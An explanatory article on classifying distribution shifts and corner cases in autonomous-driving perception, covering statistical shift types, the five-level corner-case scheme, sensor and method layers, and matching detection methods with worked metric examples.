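# How distribution shifts in autonomous driving perception are classified, from pixel defects to dangerous scenarios

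## What is distribution shift in a driving system's perception?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. In automated driving, the term mostly concerns perception, the part of the system that turns sensor signals into a description of the road. Engineers train perception models on a finite set of recordings, which cannot include every combination of street, weather and objects. A network trained on images of dry, sunny streets, for example, will eventually receive an image of a foggy one. Since about 2019, researchers, many of them at German universities and car companies, have tried to classify these differences. They use terms from both statistics and safety engineering, which are not always consistent with each other.

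### From sensor signal to label

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception models identify objects and surfaces in the recordings, planning software predicts what could happen next and picks a course of action, and low-level controllers steer and brake. Errors in one step carry over to later steps, so the planning software cannot plan to brake for a pedestrian who is missing from its input.

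Perception consists of several tasks. Object detection draws a box around each car or pedestrian and names its class. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel of an image. Motion prediction estimates a road user's future positions from past ones. The result is a trajectory, which *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues) defines as a time series of states. The next state depends on context as well as on earlier states, so most predictions will fail when a pedestrian stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes.

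One example is a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of street images. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded the images while driving through 50 cities, mostly in Germany and otherwise in neighbouring countries, in spring, summer and autumn (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). They left out heavy rain and snow because they thought these conditions need specialised techniques and datasets. *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020) notes that the recordings also come from daytime. Annotators labelled 5,000 images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each; 2,975 of these are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The benchmark leaves out the rarest of the 30 labelled classes and keeps 19, which include road, building, sky, person, car and bicycle but no class for animals.

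Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) built a network of this type in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*. For every pixel, it scores each of the 19 classes and assigns the one with the highest score. It has no class for "something else", so it labels an unknown object as a known one, often with high confidence.

The usual measure of such a network is intersection over union (IoU). For one class,

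IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that the network correctly gave to the class, FP those it wrongly gave to it, and FN those it missed. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 900 pixels as person, 800 of them correctly. Then TP is 800, FP is 100, FN is 200, and the IoU is 800/1,100, or 0.73. The mean over classes is the mIoU: if road scores 0.95 and car 0.90, the mIoU of the three classes is 0.86.

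Large objects dominate this measure because Cordts and colleagues add up the pixels of the whole test set. If a test set contains only two pedestrians, a nearby one who covers 5,000 pixels and a distant one who covers 50, a network that outlines the first perfectly and misses the second has an IoU for person of 5,000/5,050, or 0.99. Cordts and colleagues therefore also report a version that weights each pixel in inverse proportion to the size of its object. That version gives 0.50 for the same two pedestrians.

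### Covariate, label, concept and semantic shift

Write x for an image and y for its correct labels. The training distribution p(x, y) is the probability of each pairing of image and labels under the process that produced the training data: these cities and seasons, this camera, these instructions to annotators. The 2,975 training images are a sample from it. It splits in two ways,

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

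Here p(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, p(y | x) is the probability of the labels given the image, p(y) is how often each label occurs, and p(x | y) is how things with a given label look. The types of shift differ in which of these factors changes between training and use.

In a covariate shift the images change and their relation to the labels does not:

p_use(x) ≠ p_train(x), while p_use(y | x) = p_train(y | x).

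Driving at night with the Cityscapes network is the standard example. The correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change in the dark, but the network performs worse because it has learned only an approximation of p(y | x), fitted mostly to daytime images. Hodge and colleagues list other causes of distribution shift: a camera that produces blurred images, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, training data that over-represent some conditions, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

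Conditions vary even in fair weather, so a mild covariate shift exists within Cityscapes, and such a shift can raise a network's score as well as lower it. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and tested it on subsets of the test set. It scored 3.8 percentage points better on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the reason and used outside temperature as a check. The score rose by 4.5 points on cold days and fell by 0.9 on warm ones. Training for either condition improved results on that condition but not on the balanced set.

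Label shift is a change in how often the classes occur, with their appearance unchanged:

p_use(y) ≠ p_train(y), while p_use(x | y) = p_train(x | y).

A car that moves from the inner city to the suburbs undergoes something close to this. Cityscapes has on average 7.0 people per finely annotated image; KITTI, an older dataset with quieter suburban traffic around Karlsruhe, has 0.8. The people look much the same and there are far fewer of them. (The match is only approximate, since the two datasets also differ in camera and background.)

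Concept shift leaves the images alone and changes what they mean:

p_use(x) = p_train(x), while p_use(y | x) ≠ p_train(y | x).

If a manufacturer starts counting someone standing on an electric scooter as a "rider" instead of a "person", the network's old answer becomes wrong even though the image hasn't changed.

Semantic shift, in the sense most useful for perception, is the arrival of something that belongs to no class in the training data. For some label y*,

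p_train(y*) = 0, while p_use(y*) > 0.

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bear in the middle of a residential street. The Cityscapes network has to assign it to one of 19 classes, none of which is a bear. A milder form is an unfamiliar variant of a familiar class, such as a pedestrian on crutches. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover both label shift and concept shift, and they illustrate label shift with the addition of a new class. The narrower usage helpfully distinguishes the bear from a drop in the number of pedestrians, which needs a different remedy.

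### Out-of-distribution inputs and the operational design domain

A distribution shift concerns a whole population of inputs. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes a single input x for which p_train(x) is very small. Either can occur without the other. In the quiet suburb, the distribution has shifted, although any single image might have come from Cityscapes. An input can also be OOD when the distribution hasn't shifted, as Koopman explains with lottery tickets in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A sample of a million Powerball tickets will probably contain no grand prize, even though the grand prize is part of the distribution. Rare road events are likewise missing from training data without any change in the world.

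Another boundary is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving system is designed to operate. The manufacturer defines the ODD. A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarised the draft, which required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

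The training data may not cover the whole ODD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned to recognise the rare sign from only a handful of training images. The model may also miss a sign that the training data do cover because the developers set up the training poorly, but that error doesn't involve distribution shift. Similarly, if a manufacturer includes night driving in the ODD but trains only on the daytime images in Cityscapes, a car driving at night is within its ODD but outside its training distribution.

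Engineers catch such inputs with a detector that scores each image or pixel for abnormality. Papers often use two measures of the detector's quality. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. If two abnormal images score 0.9 and 0.6, and four normal ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the abnormal image scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

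FPR@95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where the detector recognises 95% of the target class. If the abnormal images are the target and there are only two, the detector must catch both. The threshold must then drop to 0.6, where one normal image in four sets off a false alarm, so FPR@95 is 25%. Some papers make the normal inputs the target class, which changes the figure, so readers should check which class each paper uses before comparing results. Hodge and colleagues want safety requirements to specify a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate because developers can measure it. When the detector classifies individual pixels, even a 1% false-alarm rate means about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a two-megapixel image.

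### Frame, scene and scenario

A frame is one image from a sensor. In *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues define a scene as a snapshot of the environment that includes the fixed scenery, everything that moves or could move, the state and abilities of all actors and observers, and the relations among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes and so has duration. They chose a snapshot because an earlier definition let a scene last as long as, say, an overtaking manoeuvre, which made it hard to tell when one scene ended and the next began. BSI (2023), the British standards body, also defines a scene as a snapshot of a scenario, and *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still treats the definitions by Ulbrich and colleagues as standard.

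A single frame can leave out something important. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) shows three successive images of an intersection. A pedestrian is visible in the first and last images but not in the middle one, so a description based on the middle image alone would omit the pedestrian. The Cityscapes network has the same limit. Each finely annotated image is the twentieth frame of a 30-frame snippet lasting under two seconds, and the network labels only that frame.

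### Corner cases and edge cases

Many unusual inputs make no difference to driving, and Bolte and colleagues accounted for this when they defined a corner case. *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, 2023) calls theirs the first definition for automated driving. Under it, a corner case exists if there is a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the picture is unpredictable, but it does not count because it is in the sky. A pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path is a relevant object in an irrelevant location. Bolte and colleagues also exclude strange events that are predictable, because they reason that the driving system will take suitable action anyway.

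The proposed detector follows the definition step by step. One model predicts the current frame from the preceding ones and subtracts the real frame from the prediction; a large error marks something unpredictable. A segmentation network supplies the class and place of each object, and the detector combines the two results into a score between 0 and 1 for each frame. Only the eight of the 19 classes that can move, such as person and bicycle, count as relevant. This restriction is severe, because a fallen tree across the whole lane would not qualify if the network labeled it as vegetation, as it presumably would. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) calls the definition ambiguous. Rival definitions start from the training data or from the model's errors.

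A corner case in this sense need not be OOD. For example, a child who runs out from behind a parked car may produce a sequence of ordinary images. Conversely, the aircraft may well be OOD for a network trained on street scenes, but it is not a corner case.

Safety engineers also use the term "edge case", but sources distinguish it from a corner case in different ways. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions, each of which designers should expect, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. It defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention. The icy-road combination is an edge case only if it is infrequent and has some new effect that the system cannot handle without special work. A light haze, unremarkable to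 a human driver, is an edge case if perception fails in it. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) instead defines an edge case as a situation with one rare but plausible parameter value, and a corner case as a situation that combines several such values.

Koopman has since moved closer to the statistical view and now recommends using "edge case" for anything that the training data under-represent or omit, however common it is on the road. Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A combination of familiar objects can also be an edge case. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a movable one both involve a person, a pole and a sign, all of which are surely in the training data. After stopping, the car should drive on in the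 first case but stay put in the second.

### Why researchers sort the cases

A list of individual distribution shifts would never end. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that if the pool of rarely triggered defects is practically infinite, removing even many of them one by one does not materially improve safety. A list of kinds of shift is more manageable, and a developer can use it at several points.

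Classifying unusual cases helps developers decide what training data to collect. For example, they can add night images to the Cityscapes dataset, but more images won't repair a camera with dead pixels. Bolte and colleagues propose running a detector over large archives of video, storing only the unusual parts and showing the model those images more often in training. For testing, Bogdoll and colleagues want machine-readable descriptions of corner cases, so that a simulator can generate variants of a case such as a pedestrian ahead of the car in the glare of a low winter sun. A monitor in the moving car could use the same descriptions to identify glare, and the software that merges the sensor data could then give more weight to lidar or radar.

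The type of corner case also limits which monitors can work, since a detector that processes single frames cannot detect a danger that develops over several seconds. Breitenstein and colleagues therefore arrange corner cases in five levels, from the pixel to the scenario, by how hard they are to detect in theory.

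## What are the five levels, and how is a case assigned to one?

*Systematization of Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* introduced the five levels in 2020. Jasmin Breitenstein, Jan-Aike Termöhlen and Tim Fingscheidt of the Technical University of Braunschweig wrote it with Daniel Lipinski of Volkswagen. Their 2021 follow-up, the paper with the bear in the street, gives example situations for every level, described so that a team could film them, and suggests ways to detect each type. Both papers cover only camera images.

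### From pixel to scene

At the pixel level, the recorded values are wrong or look wrong. A global outlier affects all or much of the image. For example, the sun overexposes the picture as the car leaves a tunnel, or an oncoming car with badly adjusted headlights blinds the camera at night. A local outlier affects one or a few pixels, such as dead pixels in a camera that has fallen, or dirt on the windscreen.

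The domain level has a single type, the domain shift, which is a large and constant change in appearance (a covariate shift, in statistical terms). It can come from the weather, the place or the time of day. Examples include a city after days of heavy snow, a trip to the countryside with a system trained only on urban data, and a dark, rainy street full of oncoming traffic.

Object-level cases are single-point anomalies, meaning objects of an unknown class or unfamiliar variants of a known one. Besides the bear and the pedestrian on crutches, Breitenstein and colleagues list a person with a rollator (a wheeled walking frame). Another example is the shadow of a pedestrian still hidden behind a wall. A human driver might slow down on seeing it, but Cityscapes has no class for shadows.

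At the scene level, familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar arrangement. In a contextual anomaly, a known object is in an unusual place, such as a tree that a storm has blown onto the street or a car parked on the sidewalk. In a collective anomaly, known objects appear in unusual numbers, such as in a demonstration, a rush-hour traffic jam or a construction site with many more signs than the junction usually has. Each of these anomalies can be seen in a single image.

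### Three kinds of scenario

Scenario-level cases are patterns that develop over a sequence of images, though any one image may look normal. Their type depends on whether the training data contain similar situations and whether there is a risk of collision.

| | Collision threatens | No increased danger of collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen in training** | Risky scenario | Ordinary driving |
| **Not seen in training** | Anomalous scenario | Novel scenario |

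Overtaking a cyclist and squeezing past an oncoming car in a narrow street are risky scenarios. The main example of an anomalous scenario is a person who steps onto the road from behind a parked construction trailer. Another is a driver who ignores a stop sign at a junction where houses block the view. Novel scenarios include entering a freeway, if the training data lack it, and driving over a railway crossing with open gates. The fourth combination, familiar and safe, has no name in the scheme because it is not a corner case.

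The lower row of the table relies on a distinction that Bolte and colleagues had already drawn between anomalies, which depart from normal behaviour, and novelties, which depart from the training data but may be normal. The two coincide only if the training data are diverse enough to represent normality well. With a small dataset, many novelties are normal cases that the data lack, like the freeway entrance.

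The 2021 paper also adopts Bolte and colleagues' definition of a corner case, which requires an unpredictable object, but the five levels cover more than that. They include dead pixels, which are not objects, and overtaking a cyclist, which is usually predictable. The levels are therefore safer to treat as a classification of unusual inputs in general than as subdivisions of that definition.

Researchers still use the scenario level, sometimes with changes. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) built a test called DashBench from 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories, all at this level. They began with the risky, novel and anomalous types but split the clips by whether a collision occurred, which anyone can check by watching the clip. Whether a situation was "seen in training" depends on which of the 25 models they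 tested is being considered, and can't be determined for a model whose training data are secret. The drawback of splitting by outcome is that near misses and harmless oddities fall into the same group.

### What the order means

Breitenstein and colleagues order the levels by theoretical difficulty of detection. They expect this order to hold in most cases but do not test it experimentally. The examples make it plausible. An overexposed image can be detected from brightness values alone. Flagging a bear requires some model of the known classes, and flagging a fallen tree requires both recognising the tree and having a record of where trees usually stand. Detecting the pedestrian behind the trailer requires several frames.

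A case's level does not depend on how dangerous or common it is. A camera blinded by the sun may miss a pedestrian straight ahead, but this case is at the lowest level, while the open railway crossing is at the highest level and endangers nobody. Cars overtake cyclists every day and hardly ever meet a lion, another of the paper's object-level examples, but the cyclist is two levels above the lion.

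Developers who want to rank cases by danger therefore need a different classification. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, argue that classifying objects or appearances is not enough for testing planning software, because risk depends on where the hazard is, whether it conflicts with the car's path and what the car can do about it. For example, the car may have to stop if another vehicle blocks the lane, yield if that vehicle occupies a junction, or steer around it if there is room. They sort their 21 test tasks into six families by type of conflict, such as lane blockage or sudden emergence. A bear and a fallen tree across the lane would presumably both be lane blockages, although one is an object-level case and the other a scene-level case.

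Luo and colleagues tested seven planners by using an image-editing model to insert hazards into real street images, then checking whether the planned path ran through the hazard. It did in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes, depending on the planner. These figures measure whether a planner reacts sensibly to a hazard, not whether a detector recognises the input as unusual.

### Assigning a case to a level

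The 2021 paper offers definitions and examples rather than a step-by-step procedure, but the definitions imply one.

1. Does it take several frames to recognise what is unusual? If so, the case belongs to the scenario level, and the table above gives its type.
2. If one image is enough, has the camera failed to record the street properly? Then it is a pixel-level case: a global outlier if much of the image is affected, a local one if only a few pixels are.
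3. If the recording is sound, does the image as a whole look different from the training images? Then it is a domain shift.
4. If only part of the image is unusual, do the training data contain this kind of object? If they don't, it is a single-point anomaly. If they do, it is a contextual anomaly when the place is unusual and a collective anomaly when the number is.

Many cases are easy to classify with the steps above. Bogdoll and colleagues' 2021 paper on describing corner cases classifies the glare of a low winter sun as a global outlier and a pedestrian in a costume beside the road as a single-point anomaly, and the steps give the same results. Other cases depend on details that a short description leaves out.

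A leaf on the windscreen is visible in a single image and hides a small part of the street from the camera, so Breitenstein and colleagues classify it as a local outlier. A segmentation network could also reasonably label the leaf as vegetation, which would make it a known object in an unusual place. The pixel level is still the better choice because the leaf is not in the street and the car should not steer around it. A large wet leaf directly in front of the camera would be a global outlier, but Breitenstein and colleagues give no number of pixels at which a local outlier becomes a global one. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) also takes the source of a problem into account and separates dirt on the lens from dead pixels.

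The paper gives the example of a street after days of snow, with piles everywhere along the roadside. This is a domain shift because the whole street looks different, while classes such as car and person stay the same. A single heap of snow in the lane on an otherwise clear day is a local change, and if the training data contain no snow, the heap is an unknown object. The paper also counts left-hand traffic as a domain shift, but this case is harder to place. A British street may look much like a French one apart from the side on which everyone drives, so each car is arguably a contextual anomaly, and the change is global only because every car has switched sides.

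Step 4 classifies the traffic jam as a collective anomaly because cars are a known class and there are unusually many of them. What counts as unusually many depends on the training data, and *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* objects to the example because some commercial systems drive themselves only in traffic jams. A single image does not always show whether cars are in a jam or queuing at a red light. The level is the same either way, since the definition concerns only the number of cars, but the distinction would matter to a planner choosing a route.

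The fallen tree is a contextual anomaly because trees are familiar but this one is in the road. This classification assumes the network recognises a tree lying on its side. If all the trees in its training images stand upright, the fallen one is an unfamiliar variant of a known class, like the pedestrian on crutches, and belongs to the object level. *A Machine Learning Perspective* adds that the model's design matters too. A model that relies on location may treat a familiar object in a strange place as unknown. If a model recognises trees equally well anywhere in the image, the fallen tree isn't a perception problem, although the car must still stop.

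Any single image of the cyclist shows an ordinary scene of a person riding a bicycle ahead of the car. The danger depends on how the gap changes while the car passes, so the case belongs to the scenario level. It is a risky scenario if the training data include overtaking and an anomalous one if they don't. The same distinction applies to a pedestrian who is briefly hidden. The 2021 paper by Breitenstein and colleagues classifies the person behind the trailer as an anomalous scenario, while Bogdoll and colleagues classify a pedestrian who briefly disappears from view at a junction as a risky one. Neither description specifies a training set, so a reader can't check either label.

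### Cases on two levels, and users who disagree

Some cases belong to more than one level. In the 2023 paper on relevance, Breitenstein mentions a road user crossing the street in a heavily overexposed scene. The overexposure is a global outlier, and the crossing may be a risky scenario. A procedure that stops at the first matching step would record only the scenario. Recording both labels is more useful, because the scenario label alone would do little to help an engineer work out why the camera missed the person.

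*SDAC* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels some cases twice. One group of images in its simulated driving dataset shows an overturned vehicle and a person lying on the road, and the paper assigns these images to both the object level and the scene level. It also keeps only three of the five levels, leaves out pixel errors, and moves rain and fog from the domain level to the scene level. The training images contain cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles as normal classes but no trucks or buses, so a bus is an object-level anomaly in *SDAC*. It would not be one for the Cityscapes network, which has a class for buses.

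Even researchers who keep the original levels do not apply them uniformly. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) assigns a level to each of several dozen published detectors. Several of them were tested on Lost and Found, a collection of images with small obstacles on the road. The survey lists some of these under the object level and others under the scene level, sometimes even when they were tested on the same version of the images. Either label is defensible, since a piece of lost cargo is both an unknown object and something that does not belong on a road. But because detectors at different levels may have been tested on the same images, comparing results by level is only meaningful if the reader checks which images were used.

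### Which detection methods suit which level

Breitenstein and colleagues sort detectors based on deep learning into five families.

Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild normal images. The network rebuilds unusual images less accurately, so its error serves as the anomaly score. Prediction methods, such as the system by Bolte and colleagues, instead use the error in predicting the next frame.

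Generative methods are closely related to reconstruction. Some also use the distance between generated images and the training data, or the output of a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones. One method, by Lis and colleagues, generates a new street image from the labels produced by a segmentation network. If the network has labelled an unknown obstacle as road, the generated image will show road there, and the mismatch with the original reveals the obstacle.

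Confidence-score methods estimate how reliable the perception network's output is. The simplest compare the probability of the most probable class with a fixed threshold, which requires no change to the network's training. Others train an extra branch of the network to output a confidence value. Bayesian methods estimate the uncertainty in the model itself, for example by running it many times on the same input with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary.

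Feature-extraction methods reduce the image to a list of numbers that summarise its content. The detector then classifies that list or measures how far it is from the lists for normal images.

Their recommendations for each level are as follows.

| Type of case | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| Global outlier | Feature extraction, trained on labelled examples |
| Local outlier | Prediction, with simulated defects in the training images |
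| Domain shift | A measure of mismatch based on feature extraction or a generative method |
| Single-point anomaly | Confidence scores or generative methods |
| Contextual anomaly | Bayesian confidence scores, perhaps with data on where each class usually appears |
| Collective anomaly | Counting the objects of each class and setting a threshold |
| All three scenario types | Prediction |

These choices depend mainly on whether a developer can train the detector on examples of what it should find. This works well for pixel errors because overexposed images resemble one another and dead pixels are easy to add to a normal image. Prediction helps here because a dead pixel stays in place while the street moves through the picture as the car drives.

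At the object level, training a detector on examples of unusual objects defeats the purpose, because a detector trained on bears and lions may learn to find only those and still miss a sofa. Breitenstein and colleagues therefore prefer detectors trained only on normal data. They apply the same argument to novel and anomalous scenarios, which are endless in number and often too dangerous to record. For domain shifts, they similarly warn that a method trained with images from one new domain may do worse on another, so a fair test needs several domains.

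Published detectors mostly follow this pattern. In the tables of the survey by Bogdoll and colleagues, 11 of the 13 object-level detectors for cameras use confidence scores or generative methods, and four of the six scenario-level detectors use prediction. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to build, so they are only weak evidence of what works best. Only two of the 25 camera methods deal with collective anomalies. One of them learns the usual number of objects in each class from a reference dataset, then reports whether a new image contains more or fewer.

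Two of the survey's three camera detectors for domain shifts compare whole batches of images, because a single dark image could show an underpass, while a thousand probably mean it is night. A car would have to collect images for a while before such a detector could report anything, even though domain shifts are near the bottom of the order and should be easy to detect.

Detectors are also hard to compare across levels because a correct answer takes a different form at each one. Breitenstein and colleagues want a label for every pixel of an unknown object, one label for an overexposed image, and a point in time for a scenario. They suggest some kind of average to combine these into one score for a video, but leave the exact method open.

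Video language models, which answer questions about a clip in text, do not fit neatly into any of the five families. Manalu and colleagues asked 25 of them about the DashBench clips in several ways. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, achieved the best result when asked whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening and why. It answered yes for 97.8% of the clips but identified the right event in only 46.5%. Every clip contains a corner case, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on the yes-or-no question.

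## How are shifts classified by source?

In the five-level scheme, a dead pixel and a leaf on the windscreen are both local outliers, because each spoils only a small part of the image. A wiper can remove the leaf, but the dead pixel will probably stay until someone replaces the camera. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) sorts such cases by source and extends the classification from cameras to lidar and radar. The two schemes share most of their level names and two authors, Breitenstein and Fingscheidt.

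### Four layers and three sensors

The sensor layer has a hardware level for damaged or broken parts and a physical level for outside influences on a working sensor. The content layer contains the domain, object and scene levels, and the temporal layer contains the scenario level. The method layer, which is new, covers cases that come from the machine-learning model itself, for example because incomplete training data left gaps in what it learned. Bogdoll and colleagues, including Heidecker, add that experts can describe the cases in the other layers, whereas a method-layer case appears when a model reaches its limits.

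*One Ontology to Rule Them All* reproduces examples for each sensor.

| Layer and level | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor: hardware | Dead pixel, broken lens | Broken mirror, misaligned actuator | Low voltage, low temperature |
| Sensor: physical | Dirt on the lens, overexposure | Black cars disappear | Interference |
| Content: domain | Move between the EU and the US | Shape of road markings | Snow, rain |
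| Content: object | Animal | Dust cloud | Lost objects |
| Content: scene | People on a billboard | Sweeper cleaning the sidewalk | Demonstration, tree on the street |

The temporal layer has the same examples for all three sensors, including a person breaking a traffic rule and a car overtaking a cyclist.

The hardware examples for camera and lidar are similar. Many lidars sweep their laser across the street with a moving mirror, so a lidar with a broken mirror can lose part of its view, much as a camera does with a broken lens.

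Lidar can miss a black car in a way that has no obvious camera equivalent. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows an example recorded in the rain by a commercial driving system. The lidar returned a normal set of points for a white car but almost none for the black car beside it, which reflected too little light to reach the sensor's threshold. This failure doesn't fit the hardware level, because the lidar was intact, or the object and scene levels, because a car on a road is a familiar object in a familiar place. More training data would help little, because a network can't learn to find a car from points that the sensor never recorded.

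Domain shifts also differ by sensor. Nightfall transforms a camera image but hardly affects lidar, which supplies its own light. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of camera, lidar and radar faults, describes lidar as independent of ambient light but vulnerable to fog, rain and snow, which scatter the beam.

The dust cloud is harder to classify. The table lists it as an unknown object, presumably because it appears in the lidar data as a cluster of points in the road. Possenti and colleagues count airborne dust among the environmental influences on lidar, which would put it at the physical level. Both descriptions are accurate, but the choice affects whether an engineer teaches the network to recognise dust or filters it out of the signal.

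At the scene level, the billboard is mainly a problem for cameras. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors* reports that researchers at Cognata found image-recognition software mistaking pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. A lidar would measure a flat surface. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, calls many edge cases "modality-conditioned", meaning they depend on the type of sensor. A level is therefore informative only if the sensor is also named. For example, the black car in the rain is a physical-level case for the lidar but may not be a case for the camera beside it.

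### Why the pixel level splits in two

The sensor layer classifies cases by cause, whereas the old pixel level classified them by how much of the image they affect. Hardware and physical causes can each produce local or global outliers. Dead pixels and a small spot of dirt are both local outliers, but the pixels are now a hardware case and the dirt a physical one. Overexposure is global and physical, while a badly cracked lens can be a global hardware case. An engineer can record both cause and extent, as Bogdoll and colleagues do when they label the glare of a low winter sun "physical level" and "global outlier".

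The cause of a shift determines the remedy. According to Possenti and colleagues, hardware faults are typically permanent or get worse, whereas many environmental disturbances to a camera are temporary. If the sun blinds a car's camera for two seconds, the car can slow down and rely on radar until the image returns, but a car with a cracked lens has to go to a workshop.

The two kinds also fall under different safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, which includes most hardware faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, when an outside condition such as glare makes the system perform too poorly. A manufacturer that classifies glare under ISO 26262 might look for a defective part that doesn't exist. Possenti and colleagues call their mapping indicative, and say that miscalibration due to ageing could fall under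 either standard.

The distinction between hardware and environmental problems matters less for detection. Possenti and colleagues suggest the same tools for both, health indicators for each sensor and comparisons across several sensors. A monitor may therefore detect that a camera image is poor without identifying the cause. Observing the problem over time can help identify it, since a dark spot that remains after a car wash is probably not dirt.

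Rain can produce cases in two layers. Rain in the street changes the appearance of the whole scene, so it is a domain shift. Drops on the lens are a physical-level case, and they can remain after the rain has stopped. *Semantic-Drive* (2025), a system for searching driving recordings for rare cases, similarly records conditions such as heavy rain or mist in one field, and lens flare, droplets on the lens and motion blur in another. Research on laser scanners also treats the device and its surroundings separately. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023) cites some studies on mechanical, electrical and calibration errors and others on how surfaces reflect or absorb laser light.

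Some causes don't fit neatly into either level. A lidar's laser can permanently damage pixels in a camera, so an outside influence causes a hardware fault. A crack in a lens can let in moisture, which condenses and scatters light. Possenti and colleagues put such combinations in a separate category, synergistic faults, and have two more categories for calibration and software.

The software category covers cases that the hardware and physical levels leave out. Suppose a camera delivers its images 0.8 seconds late, the longest camera delay that Possenti and colleagues simulate. At 50 km/h, the car travels 11 metres in that time. Every image is sharp and shows an ordinary street, no part is broken, and nothing outside disturbs the camera, so the delay belongs to neither of those levels.

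Adding sensors doesn't always solve these problems. Possenti and colleagues argue that redundancy works reasonably well when the sun blinds a camera and the radar still measures distances, but that it can fail when two sensors disagree about position because one has shifted in its mount, since each appears to work correctly on its own. They base this on a literature review and on example faults added to single recordings, and have not yet measured how often fusion software fails in this way.

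### The method layer

Some perception errors involve nothing unusual in the street or the sensor. For example, a network might miss a pedestrian in a green shirt in front of a green hedge, even though the camera works, the weather is normal, and pedestrians and hedges are both familiar and in their usual places. None of the five levels applies. Such errors belong to the method layer, which a 2024 extension divides into input, model and deployment levels.

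The input level covers problems in the data that a model learns from or receives, such as label errors. If annotators often overlooked people in wheelchairs, the network would learn to overlook them too, even though the images are sound. Other examples are classes with too few training images and adversarial inputs, in which small changes, sometimes invisible to a human, alter the model's output. Ambiguous objects also belong here, such as a three-wheeled motorcycle that a network must label as either a car or a motorcycle.

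The model level covers errors that come from the network's design or from what it failed to learn. Researchers call uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty due to randomness or ambiguity in the data aleatoric. One way to distinguish them is to train several networks separately and compare their outputs. If five networks each give the three-wheeler a 0.5 probability of being a motorcycle, their agreement suggests that the vehicle is ambiguous. If they return 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is also 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that they have not learned enough about such vehicles. More training images should reduce the disagreement, but the vehicle will remain ambiguous as long as only those two labels exist.

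The deployment level covers mismatches between the conditions that developers specified for a model and the conditions in which it works. A sensor signal that the model needs but doesn't receive belongs here, so a camera that stops transmitting has a place in the extended scheme. So does poor calibration, where "calibration" means that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. (Possenti and colleagues use the word for the alignment and settings of a sensor.)

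Developers often calibrate a model with temperature scaling. The network computes a score z for each class, and the probability of class k becomes

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all classes and T, the temperature, is a single number fitted on validation data. With two classes that score 2 and 0, the probability of the higher-scoring class is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. If the network is right 73% of the time when it produces such scores, T = 2 is the better setting. But if the validation images all come from daytime and the network is right only half the time at night, it will still report 0.73 at night.

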